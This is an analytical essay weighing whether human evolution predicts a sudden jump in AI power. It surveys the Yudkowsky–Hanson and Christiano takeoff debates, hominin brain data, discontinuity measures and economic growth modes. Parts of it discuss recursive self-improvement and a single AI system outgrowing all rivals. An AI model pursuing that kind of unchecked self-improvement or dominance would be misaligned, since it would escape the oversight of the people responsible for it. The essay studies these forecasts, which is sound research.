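# Human evolution as evidence about sudden jumps in AI

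## The two things compared: human origins and AI takeoff

The evolutionary argument about AI takeoff uses human origins to predict how abruptly artificial intelligence will gain power. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago, and their brains still have the same main parts, but only humans build cities. If modest changes to an ape brain made that difference, the reasoning goes, a modest improvement to an AI system might one day make an equally large one.

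The argument has been part of the AI debate since 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog how AI would arrive. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive stretch to last somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for the gradual view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". The speed matters because a gradual takeoff lets people test weaker systems first and gives governments time to react, whereas in a sudden one safety measures have to be ready before anyone has seen the system they must work on.

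### Hominin history in outline

A hominin is any species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees (older texts in this debate say "hominid"). *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. That estimate doesn't quite fit the fossils, since the oldest skull that anthropologists have proposed as hominin, *Sahelanthropus* from Chad, is about seven million years old.

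Because brains rarely fossilise, researchers cast or scan the cavity of the fossil braincase and treat its volume as a close proxy for brain size. The volumes below are averages compiled in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The starting date for *Homo erectus* comes from the Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor*, and the one for *Homo sapiens* comes from Live Science's *Homo erectus*. The dates for farming and industry are conventional round figures.

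| Event | Years ago | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 5.5–6.3 million | about 350 ml in the earliest hominins; 405 ml in chimpanzees today |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* appears | 3.9 million | 446 ml |
| *Homo erectus* appears | 2 million | 959 ml in Java and China; 825 ml in early African relatives |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | 300,000 | 1,499 ml in the late Ice Age; 1,330 ml today |
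| Farming begins | 12,000 | same species |
| Industry begins | 250 | same species |

Some of these entries depend on which skulls a researcher assigns to which species. Tattersall and colleagues assign the early African fossils to a separate species, *Homo ergaster*, while others classify them as early *Homo erectus*, and they date the first certain *Homo sapiens* to about 230,000 years ago. These differences change the broad picture little. A modern human brain has a little over three times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Hominins were making stone tools before 2.8 million years ago, when their brains were barely larger than an ape's. Farming and industry both arose within the last 0.2 per cent of the time since the split, without a new species or any growth in the brain. Researchers disagree about whether brains grew and tools improved smoothly in between.

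### How AI systems improve

Current AI models acquire their abilities through training rather than having them written by hand. Developers set up a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that tunes those numbers. In the first stage, the network receives an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the procedure, called gradient descent, calculates how each number contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. To predict well, the network has to pick up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores.

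More computing power, more data and better methods all make AI systems more capable. The return on cognitive investment is how much capability these inputs add. The term also applies to biology, where the investment is brain tissue or natural selection.

At present much of that investment comes from human researchers. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Yudkowsky, in a passage Alexander quotes, illustrates this with the old pattern of engineers doubling the density of transistors every year and a half. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thought in thirty-one seconds, and it would be strange if such minds still needed eighteen months for the next doubling. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the speed-up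 should start early and build.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that such a loop is not strictly a jump, because each step may be only slightly quicker than the one before, though it could come to look like one from outside. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is capable across many domains.) The evolutionary argument does not depend on the loop, because our ancestors pulled away from the other apes without the access to their own design that an AI system might have.

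### Fast and discontinuous

A jump is progress well ahead of the earlier trend, so progress can be very fast without a jump, and a jump can be quite small. If a measure of some technology has doubled every year since records began, a 32-fold rise over the latest five years only continues the trend. If another measure has risen by 2 units a year to reach 600, and a new invention takes it to 800 five years later, it has grown by only a third. But that is still a jump, because those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate.

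That second case is the worked example in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which gives the first of two working tests. Under this test, a discontinuity is a rise far above what the past trend would have predicted. Its size is the number of years by which progress came early, which is 95 in this case. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is ten to a hundred years and large if it is more. It labels a discontinuity "robust" if it judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to mean much.

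Large, robust discontinuities happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that produced one. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, with about seven thousand years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive. About a third of the trends examined contained at least one such jump, but they were selected as likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably a good deal lower. Chess programs, as rated by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, showed no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

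The test has two weaknesses that matter for the human case. The first is that its result depends on the choice of measure and curve. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per weight but no clear advance in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were expected to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens over time. The second is that any measure that goes from zero to one, such as the number of spacecraft built by apes, counts as infinitely many years of progress in a single step, which is why AI Impacts sets such cases aside.

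Christiano's test is based on the growth of the whole economy instead. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Christiano predicts that it will double over some complete four-year period (about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles within a single year, a prediction that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated line by line. Takeoff counts as gradual in his sense if he is right, but not if the one-year doubling comes first. Alexander reports that Christiano gives the latter outcome a chance of about one in three.

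"Gradual" is a relative term here. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast. For the same reason, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* urges people to drop the usual label, "slow takeoff", and speak of smooth and sharp takeoffs instead.

It helps to put numbers through the test. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI can do any work that people do, so that world output is just human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 100 and let AI output triple every year, or quadruple:

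| Year | AI output, tripling | World output | AI output, quadrupling | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 0.8 | 101 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 3 | 103 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 13 | 113 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

With tripling, the world economy almost exactly doubles over four years, ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall, and the one-year doubling follows, so Christiano's condition is just met. With quadrupling, the economy grows by half in four years and then doubles in one, and the condition fails. AI output follows a perfectly regular curve in both cases, so AI Impacts' test shows no discontinuity when applied to AI output. When applied to world output, with today's growth as the trend, the same test shows that the last year of the quadrupling case brought 25 years of progress. The two tests can therefore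 disagree about the same history, and a claim that AI "jumped" means little unless it specifies the measure.

Yudkowsky objects to the economic test for a different reason. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep even very capable AI from raising economic output much, so growth would stay near its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore those barriers ends the world as we know it. On that view, steady growth would not be evidence against a coming sharp takeoff. Christiano's test therefore measures how readily the economy adopts AI as well as how capable the AI is.

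### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the evolutionary argument comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The biological change that separates humans from other apes was small, and it took little of evolution's time.
2. That change gave humans vastly more power over the world than any other ape has.
3. AI development resembles the biological case closely enough that a small change to an AI system could bring a similarly large gain.
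4. Therefore AI is likely to jump in power at some point.

To illustrate "little time", Alexander scales the history of AI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference to the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared. On that scale, seven million years of hominin evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI could hardly double world output, so an AI that went from chimpanzee to human level in a year would probably fail Christiano's test. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and it is, because the two histories need not run at the same relative speed. But it shows why people who take the analogy seriously worry about having little warning.

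Yudkowsky defends all three premises. In the 2021 exchange, he argues that natural selection can add only a few genes at a time. If humans still gained so many abilities so quickly, he reasons, some small changes to a mind must give it abilities in many domains at once, and AI developers could run across one too.

Hanson disputes the second premise. He agrees that humans have the power, but credits it more to people sharing knowledge than to improvements in the individual brain. AI Impacts raises a similar doubt, suggesting that language may have made human groups much cleverer without making each person much cleverer. Measurements of fossils and tools are evidence about both of the first two premises, because they show how much changed and how far the change in power lagged behind the change in anatomy.

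Christiano mostly doesn't dispute the human record, but he denies that AI development resembles it. He argues that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large, easy improvement in those abilities could go unmade for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and would have made such an improvement early. This resemblance is also at issue in two other debates. One is whether training a model corresponds to evolution or to the learning an animal does in its lifetime. The other is whether general intelligence is one mechanism, which a developer might discover all at once, or a collection of specialised tools that someone has to build one by one.

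One can also accept every premise and still doubt that the conclusion follows. Human intelligence may have been a lucky accident. Only an intelligent species can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is little evidence of how easily it evolves. Even if luck played no part, humans are only one case, which is weak evidence for a forecast about a technology.

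## Yudkowsky's case that human evolution shows large returns to intelligence

Yudkowsky argues from how much natural selection it took to turn an ape's brain into a human one. If each gain in intelligence had required many times more selection than the last, hominin progress should have slowed drastically long before reaching the human level. He finds no such slowdown in the record, and infers that selection for intelligence kept producing large gains all the way to that level. He expects researchers' efforts to produce gains at least as large because, unlike natural selection, researchers can plan. Once AI systems do the research themselves, each gain in their intelligence should help produce the next.

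### Two arguments from 2008

Yudkowsky first made the case in a dialogue, *Surprised by Brains*, a blog post from November 2008. It imagines two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans but have never come across an intelligence. Believer predicts that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries, although natural selection needs hundreds of thousands of years to produce a complex adaptation. Skeptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like this, and that there must be diminishing returns, so each addition to a brain should achieve less than the one before. Believer asks why, in that case, brains have been getting steadily larger. Skeptic attributes this to sexual selection, and Believer drops the point.

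Skeptic also asks why chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of their genome with hominins, won't be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Believer can only guess. Learning might compound during childhood, a brain might become powerful enough to control itself, or thinking might have a threshold at which "a single missing gear spells the difference between walking and flying". The dialogue helps correct for hindsight, because human dominance would have sounded absurd in advance, but it can't show that another such surprise is likely.

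*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted the same month, moves away from the single gear and suggests that one improvement led to another. Modelling other minds may have led to modelling one's own, which supported recursion and then language. Language may then have created politics, which gave an advantage to those who could outwit their rivals. Selection need not have sped up at any point. Each step happened to make the next one possible, and in chimpanzees the series never started. Yudkowsky offers this sequence as a guess and notes that the sample size is one.

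*Hard Takeoff*, from December 2008, makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is about a threshold. Yudkowsky writes that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" that general intelligence becomes far more powerful after a few final changes. He makes only this weak claim because the time since the split leaves room for a good deal of complex adaptation. He supports it with the similar layout of the two brains and the sudden sophistication of human artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago. He also notes that the analogy would fail if the last change was one of motivation, such as greater curiosity. AI would then show no matching jump, though it should be more useful at earlier stages than our ancestors were.

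Yudkowsky's other argument does not depend on a jump in human evolution. He says that hominin brains improved at a roughly constant or rising rate under roughly constant selection. If constant pressure produces constant progress, ability grows as *y = mt*, where *t* is time and *m* is the rate. Under recursive self-improvement, the pressure grows with ability, so *dy/dt = my* and growth is exponential. If ability starts at 1 and *m* is 0.1 a year, after fifty years it reaches 6 under constant pressure and 148 with feedback.

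Yudkowsky expects such a loop either to die out or to accelerate beyond what humans could follow, since only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would keep it between the two. A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* objects that *m* can take any value. That is true of the equation, and if *m* is 0.001 a year, ability doubles only every seven centuries. Hominin history may therefore be evidence about the shape of the curve, but the rate has to come from elsewhere, and Yudkowsky says in the post that he is not trying to calculate one.

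### What growing brains imply

Yudkowsky (2013) develops the steady-returns argument in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argues against the view that returns to intelligence soon diminish so sharply that each equal gain takes, say, ten times as much computing power as the one before. If this were true, an AI's progress would stall however hard it tried to improve itself.

He begins with how much energy the brain uses. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the evolutionary value of general intelligence, the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. That energy could instead support a stronger immune system. If a little more energy would produce more surviving offspring in the immune system than in the brain, selection will shift energy to the immune system until the difference disappears.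 In a species near equilibrium, the last unit of energy should therefore add about the same number of surviving offspring whichever organ uses it.

Suppose that a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it does the same thinking on 19 per cent of the body's energy. Whether the brain then shrinks or grows depends on how much extra neurons would help the animal. An animal that can already outwit deer may gain nothing from further thinking, so selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses. Similarly, someone whose rooms are already bright enough just pays a smaller electricity bill after switching to efficient light bulbs. The brain should also shrink if extra neurons add little extra thinking, perhaps because one part of the brain scales badly and limits the rest.

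Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominin brains that extra brain tissue was still producing useful thought and that extra thought still led to more offspring. This growth fits a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount spent on it. For example, more efficient lighting can raise total spending on light because light has become a better buy.

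This assumes that the algorithms improved. Yudkowsky thinks they did because strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* had been enough to make a human, the process would probably have taken much less time.

A small model shows how much the inference proves. Let a brain of size *b* do cognitive work *w = ab*, where *a* is the efficiency of its algorithms. Each unit of tissue costs *c*, and the work brings a benefit in offspring of *F(w)*. The best size is the one at which the last unit of tissue just pays for itself, so that *aF′(ab) = c*, where *F′* is the benefit of one more unit of work. Then double the efficiency:

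| How the benefit depends on cognitive work | Best brain size afterwards |
|---|---|
| It stops at a ceiling the animal has already reached | half as large |
| It rises with the logarithm of work | unchanged |
| It rises with the square root of work | twice as large |

In general, better algorithms lead to larger brains only if each doubling of cognitive work brings more benefit than the last. This condition rules out logarithmic returns, the curve assumed in the fizzle scenario, but not square-root returns, under which ten times the benefit takes a hundred times the work. So the evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim that returns did not diminish sharply, but not the stronger claim that they did not diminish at all.

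A rival explanation is that hominin brains grew because more energy became available to them. The expensive-tissue hypothesis, which *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* summarises, holds that a richer diet let hominins manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain. In the model, this amounts to a fall in *c*. With logarithmic returns, cutting *c* to a third would triple the best brain size with no improvement in the algorithms, and hominin brains did roughly triple. This is a serious objection, but hominins may have owed some of their richer diet to tools and skill, and to that extent the diet was itself a return on intelligence.

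A recent model gives reason to doubt that hominin brain size evolved through selection on the brain's costs and benefits. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, simulates how bodies develop and evolve together, and reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the simulation, brains expand without any direct selection for brain size. Selection favours fertility, in the form of more mature ovarian follicles, and the way bodies develop makes larger brains genetically correlated with those follicles.

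If that is right, Yudkowsky's comparison of the brain with the immune system misdescribes the cause, but his conclusion that intelligence brings large returns is better supported. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that brains in the model hold skills for getting energy, and that a human-sized brain evolves only when the returns to learning those skills diminish weakly. The model is simplified, in that females reproduce by cloning and have the same chance of survival at every age. Its support for large returns is also complicated because González-Forero links the weakly diminishing returns with knowledge that people accumulate from one another, which is Hanson's explanation of human success.

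### What brain size leaves open

Yudkowsky acknowledges that brain size alone settles little, because algorithms and volume changed together and the record can't show what a larger brain would have achieved with the old algorithms. He estimates that human brains are four times the size of chimpanzee brains, a figure that is somewhat too high but still far below a hundredfold. He takes this to refute the idea that the human level required exponentially more hardware. According to *Hard Takeoff*, evolution took about five million years to enlarge the hominin brain fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

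The record also doesn't show what returns brains larger than ours would bring. Difficult births could explain why heads stopped growing even if brains three times larger would have been brilliant. But some people with unusually large heads were born safely, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent times. He allows that returns may have levelled off enough for better algorithms to shrink the brain. Average brain volume has fallen since the late Ice Age. If growing brains are a sign of good returns, shrinking brains suggest that the returns eventually became poorer. Yudkowsky can reply that the returns may have become poorer only in number of offspring. His example is John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, who had one child.

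Differences between living people reveal little about the returns to brain size. Brain size and measured IQ correlate at about 0.3, which childhood nutrition or disease might partly explain. Some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average and are not superintelligent. Von Neumann produced many times as much as an ordinary person with a brain less than twice the ordinary size, so Yudkowsky suspects that most such differences come from factors other than brain volume.

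### The pace of hominin progress

Yudkowsky's second line of evidence is how long selection took. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. If the later improvement had been ten times as hard to find, it should have taken roughly 32 million years.

Yudkowsky raises the objection himself that anyone can pick three named fossils with convenient dates. The comparison means nothing unless the two intervals contain similar amounts of cognitive improvement. He replies that throat shapes, preserved tools, campfires and brain sizes all appear to have changed at a steady or moderately increasing rate.

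For brain size this is about right. On Tattersall and colleagues' averages, volume rose by a factor of 1.85 from *Australopithecus afarensis* to the earliest African members of the *Homo erectus* group, and by a factor of 1.8 from there to late Ice Age humans, with each increase taking roughly two million years. Proportional growth was therefore nearly constant, and growth in millilitres sped up. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, brain size changed little between six and four million years ago, and the great expansion began only 2.5 million years ago. A slow start followed by fast growth is hard to reconcile with steadily diminishing returns, but it might mean that selection began to favour something new, which is the interpretation Christiano prefers.

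The averages may also mislead about the process that produced them. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) cites an argument by the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge that hominin species hardly changed during their existence. On their view, the trend to larger brains arose because some species did better than others. Large brains would still have been worth having, but the trend would be weak evidence of how hard it was for selection within a population to find each further improvement, which is what Yudkowsky wants to estimate.

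### The missing rivals

Yudkowsky argues that if returns to intelligence had diminished strongly, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. Chimpanzees should have had time to develop protolanguage, a simple form of speech with little grammar, while hominins were struggling to get from protolanguage to full syntax. He makes a comparison with poison, which millions of species have, though none has a poison so superior that it has come to dominate the others.

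But intelligence helps in almost any way of life, while a better poison doesn't let a snake live like a jellyfish. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* attributes human dominance to this generality, because people can adapt any niche to themselves. A species with only a small lead in intelligence might then crowd out every species close to it. If so, we would expect a single survivor whatever the shape of the returns to intelligence. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this possibility in his discussion of rivals.

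The fossils give it some support, because near rivals existed until recently. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that Neanderthal brains were in the same size range as ours and that Neanderthals went extinct about 40,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from Indonesia, had a brain of around 430 ml and made sophisticated tools between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Humans have been without close competitors for less than 1 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees.

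Those rivals were all hominins, though, and had inherited much of their ability from ancestors they shared with us, so they don't show a separate lineage catching up. Chimpanzees are the better test, because they survived, had the same six million years and never developed protolanguage. Suppression by hominins can hardly explain that, since for more than half of the period hominin brains were scarcely larger than a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky also points out that the genes that improved hominin brains never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, so chimpanzees could not copy the changes. Their failure to catch up therefore supports his case, provided that selection was pushing chimpanzees towards language at all.

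### How much selection can build

The case also depends on how much new machinery selection could have added since the split. If the human brain contained a vast amount of it, large gains in ability would be no sign of large returns. Population genetics supplies two approximate formulas, which Yudkowsky had already explained in a 2007 post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Suppose that carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else, in a population of *N*:

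- Chance that the mutation spreads to the whole population ≈ 2*s*
- Generations it takes, if it spreads ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s*

An advantage of 3 per cent, which is large for a single mutation, gives *s* = 0.03 and a chance of success of only 6 per cent. In most of the other cases, the first few carriers happen to leave too few children and the mutation dies out. For a population of 500,000, the natural logarithm of *N* is about 13.12, so the time is 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is nearly 22,000 years.

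Both formulas are accurate enough for this purpose. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports a simulation that introduced a single beneficial mutation into a population of 250,000 and repeated the trial 200,000 times for each value of *s*. The success rate was close to 2*s* when *s* was small and fell below it as *s* grew. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* divides 2*s* by the variance in the number of offspring, so a beneficial mutation is more easily lost where luck plays a large part in who reproduces. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives a more exact expression for the time, which yields about 730 generations for the same case.

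Waiting for the mutation to occur can take even longer. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* estimates that in a population of a million, a given DNA mutation might occur once in a hundred generations. With a 6 per cent chance of success each time, it would have to occur about 17 times on average, which would take some 1,700 generations.

These delays add up only when one change depends on another, because selection can favour many unrelated mutations at once. For example, mutation B might give a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals who also carry A. While 1 per cent of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. B has to wait until A is common, and a third change that relies on both has to wait for B. Yudkowsky calls this limit serial depth.

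Six million years contain about 240,000 generations of 25 years, enough for roughly 270 mutations with a 3 per cent advantage if each had to spread through the population before the next began. More could fit if their spread overlapped, though time spent waiting for the right mutations to arise would reduce the number. That is very little change compared with what hundreds of millions of years of evolution put into the ape brain, but 270 changes that each depended on the last could still build something elaborate. The formulas alone therefore don't prove that the human additions were slight, and much of the argument has to rest on anatomy. Yudkowsky points out that the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with a bigger prefrontal cortex and no new major organ.

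### Stronger selection and arms races

Elapsed time is a poor measure of investment in the brain if selection on brains intensified along the way, and Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly did. The more hominins did with their brains, the more their success would have depended on who had the better brain, whereas a contest between scorpions might depend on armour. He considers an extreme case in which selection on brains was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* appeared than before. The last 1.8 million years might then account for as much investment in the brain as all the time since the first multicellular animals.

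A thousandfold increase in selection pressure can't come from speeding up single mutations, because a carrier who already has 3 per cent more children can't have thirty times as many instead. It would have to come from selection on many more mutations at once, and *Hard Takeoff* notes that these compete, because the more one trait affects who breeds, the less any other trait can. Changes that depend on one another would still have to occur in sequence, which may be why human and chimpanzee brains look so alike despite the stronger selection.

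Yudkowsky's main reply is that stronger selection would not save the case for diminishing returns. If improvements became so hard to find that a mutation's typical advantage fell from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, each mutation would have a 0.6 per cent chance of spreading and would need about 8,750 generations, or 220,000 years, to do it. Only 27 could spread one after another in six million years. Evolution would nearly have stopped, and it plainly didn't. So anyone who believes there was a huge amount of selection has to accept that it produced a huge difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees. The returns would then be proportional to the investment, rather than better than proportional as they first appeared. Proportional returns are enough for Yudkowsky's argument, since feedback would turn them into exponential growth.

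This reply measures a mutation's benefit by the number of children it brings, while the argument about AI concerns problem-solving, and the two need not rise together. If everyone wants the wittiest mate, a barely noticeable gain in wit may bring many more children. Mutations would then keep spreading at a good pace even as each added less ability than the last. This is the objection that Believer let drop in *Surprised by Brains*. In 2013 Yudkowsky accepts it in part. He says that to whatever extent such runaway selection occurred, we should lower our estimate of the returns that carry over to a machine working on, say, protein folding, where being slightly better brings no outsized reward.

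He treats it as a modest correction and thinks that finding diminishing returns in the record would still take a "baroque interpretation". But the problem extends beyond courtship. Any contest in which people compete mainly with one another can disproportionately reward a small advantage, and the cascade he proposed in 2008 involved politics and outwitting others as well as sexual selection. The social brain hypothesis, which *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* credits to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, also holds that primate brains grew mainly to manage relationships. Its proponents cite the correlation between neocortex size and group size.

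Work by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles supports Yudkowsky's case. They warn that a correlation between brain size and group size doesn't show which caused the other, since brains that grew for other reasons might make larger groups possible. In their model, individuals get energy by solving problems alone, in cooperation, or in competition with other individuals or groups. Brains expand to human size because of environmental challenges that individuals face alone, not because of cooperation or competition. If other models give the same result, Yudkowsky's case should need only a small discount for arms races. For now the result rests on one family of simulations, so the discount could still be large.

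### From *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* in the laboratory

Evolution's record bears on AI only if a problem's difficulty for natural selection is evidence about its difficulty for engineers. Yudkowsky argues that selection's difficulty sets an upper limit on the engineers', so what selection managed by blind trial should be easier for people who can plan, even though selection had a head start of hundreds of millions of years. An engineer can hold a whole design in mind, change several parts together and test the result in imagination, while selection must find a path on which every intermediate form works. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are highly efficient, and one exists inside the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times.

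He then imagines that engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He says it would be astonishing if they needed another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because natural selection took vastly longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to us. For the second stage to take that long, it would have to be hard for engineers in a way it was not for selection. If engineering time were exactly proportional to evolutionary time, counting from the Cambrian period 500 million years ago, eighty years for the first stage would imply about three and a half months for the second, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim this much precision.

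The stages up to *Homo erectus* could be far easier for engineers than for natural selection, and the remaining ones only slightly easier, in which case both stretches could take about eighty years. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible but improbable, because nothing we have observed suggests that the difficulty changes sharply at that point. He also argues from anatomy that anyone who can build *Homo erectus* can already build a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and the systems that recognise objects. Human intelligence looks like a small addition to what chimpanzees already have, so it would be odd for engineers to build the larger part and then fail at the addition.

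Yudkowsky's argument depends on his answer to the possibility that selection on brains grew stronger. For the stretch after *Homo erectus* to match everything before it, selection would have to have been nearly 300 times stronger, which is well within the thousandfold increase he was willing to consider. If it was that much stronger, a second eighty years would not be surprising. He says that his astonishment already allows for stronger recent selection, so he must doubt that the increase was that large. His best reason for doubting it is the similarity of human and chimpanzee brains.

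Yudkowsky notes an exception in a footnote. If someone from the future told him that the two stretches had taken equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything much like *Homo erectus*. His precedent is chess programs, which beat people by methods unlike a human player's and have a skill that doesn't carry over to anything else. The prediction of a short last stretch therefore applies to an AI that reaches a hominin's level by having a hominin's general abilities. An AI that got there with a collection of narrower skills might still have most of the distance to go.

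## Hanson's case that shared knowledge made the difference

Hanson credits human success to shared knowledge more than to better individual brains. Through a process known as cumulative culture, our ancestors copied one another's discoveries and added to them, until their knowledge included things no individual could have invented. If he is right, the human case is a precedent for a whole population growing faster, but weak evidence that a single AI system could overtake everyone else.

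*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008, the transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and some later statements. In 2008, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent. They disagreed more about whether AI would start changing the world from one place than about how fast it might do so.

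### Who could copy whom

In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson argues that most innovators depend on what they learn from others, so a system working alone would need an enormous advantage to outgrow a world that shares its discoveries. He is responding to the argument that recursive self-improvement lets a machine grow faster than its human rivals, and that the fastest-growing system eventually wins however far behind it started.

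Hanson accepts that the first humans gained far more than other species. But chimpanzees couldn't acquire the new human genes, and they couldn't copy or complement humans well enough to benefit from what humans learned. When people later began to farm, their neighbours could copy them. Hanson estimates that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over territory, and half from locals imitating them and interbreeding with them. The first industrial regions took a still smaller share of the gains, because they needed trading partners and couldn't keep their methods secret. Hanson expects the pioneers' share to keep falling with AI.

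Hanson's example of a group that tried to improve itself alone is the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968, the team could demonstrate video conferencing and linked documents, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive than its rivals. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

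Yudkowsky objects that a computer mouse is nothing like a better brain. If an AI found an improved algorithm for thinking, people couldn't install it in their own heads, so they would be in the position of the chimpanzees. Hanson asks why other AIs couldn't adopt it. Yudkowsky answers that AI projects mostly write their own code and so resemble separate species more than firms in one economy. Even if Hanson is right that other AIs could adopt it, his argument only makes it less likely that one AI will dominate the others. As Yudkowsky pointed out at the end of the 2011 debate, everyone with a biological brain could still be left behind.

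### Three modes of growth

Hanson bases his own forecast on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fits curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. For most of that period the estimates are based on population, since people lived close to subsistence and higher output mainly meant more people. He treats history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time.

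Hanson uses the formula (*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*) to join an old mode with output *x* to a new one with output *y*. When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. The larger *a* is, the sharper the change of mode. The best-fit value of *a* is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which helped farming and freed workers from it.

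| Mode | Date it became dominant | Doubling time | Doublings of output in the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

Farming grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson also includes an earlier growth mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Foraging grew about 150 times as fast as that. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

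In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson predicts that the economy's doubling time will fall from 15 years to between a week and a month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. His best guess at the cause is software copies of human brains, because factories could then produce labour, the economy's scarcest input. That change would barely leave time for the full four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires. Hanson's forecast could therefore count as a sharp takeoff, even though no single system pulls far ahead of the rest.

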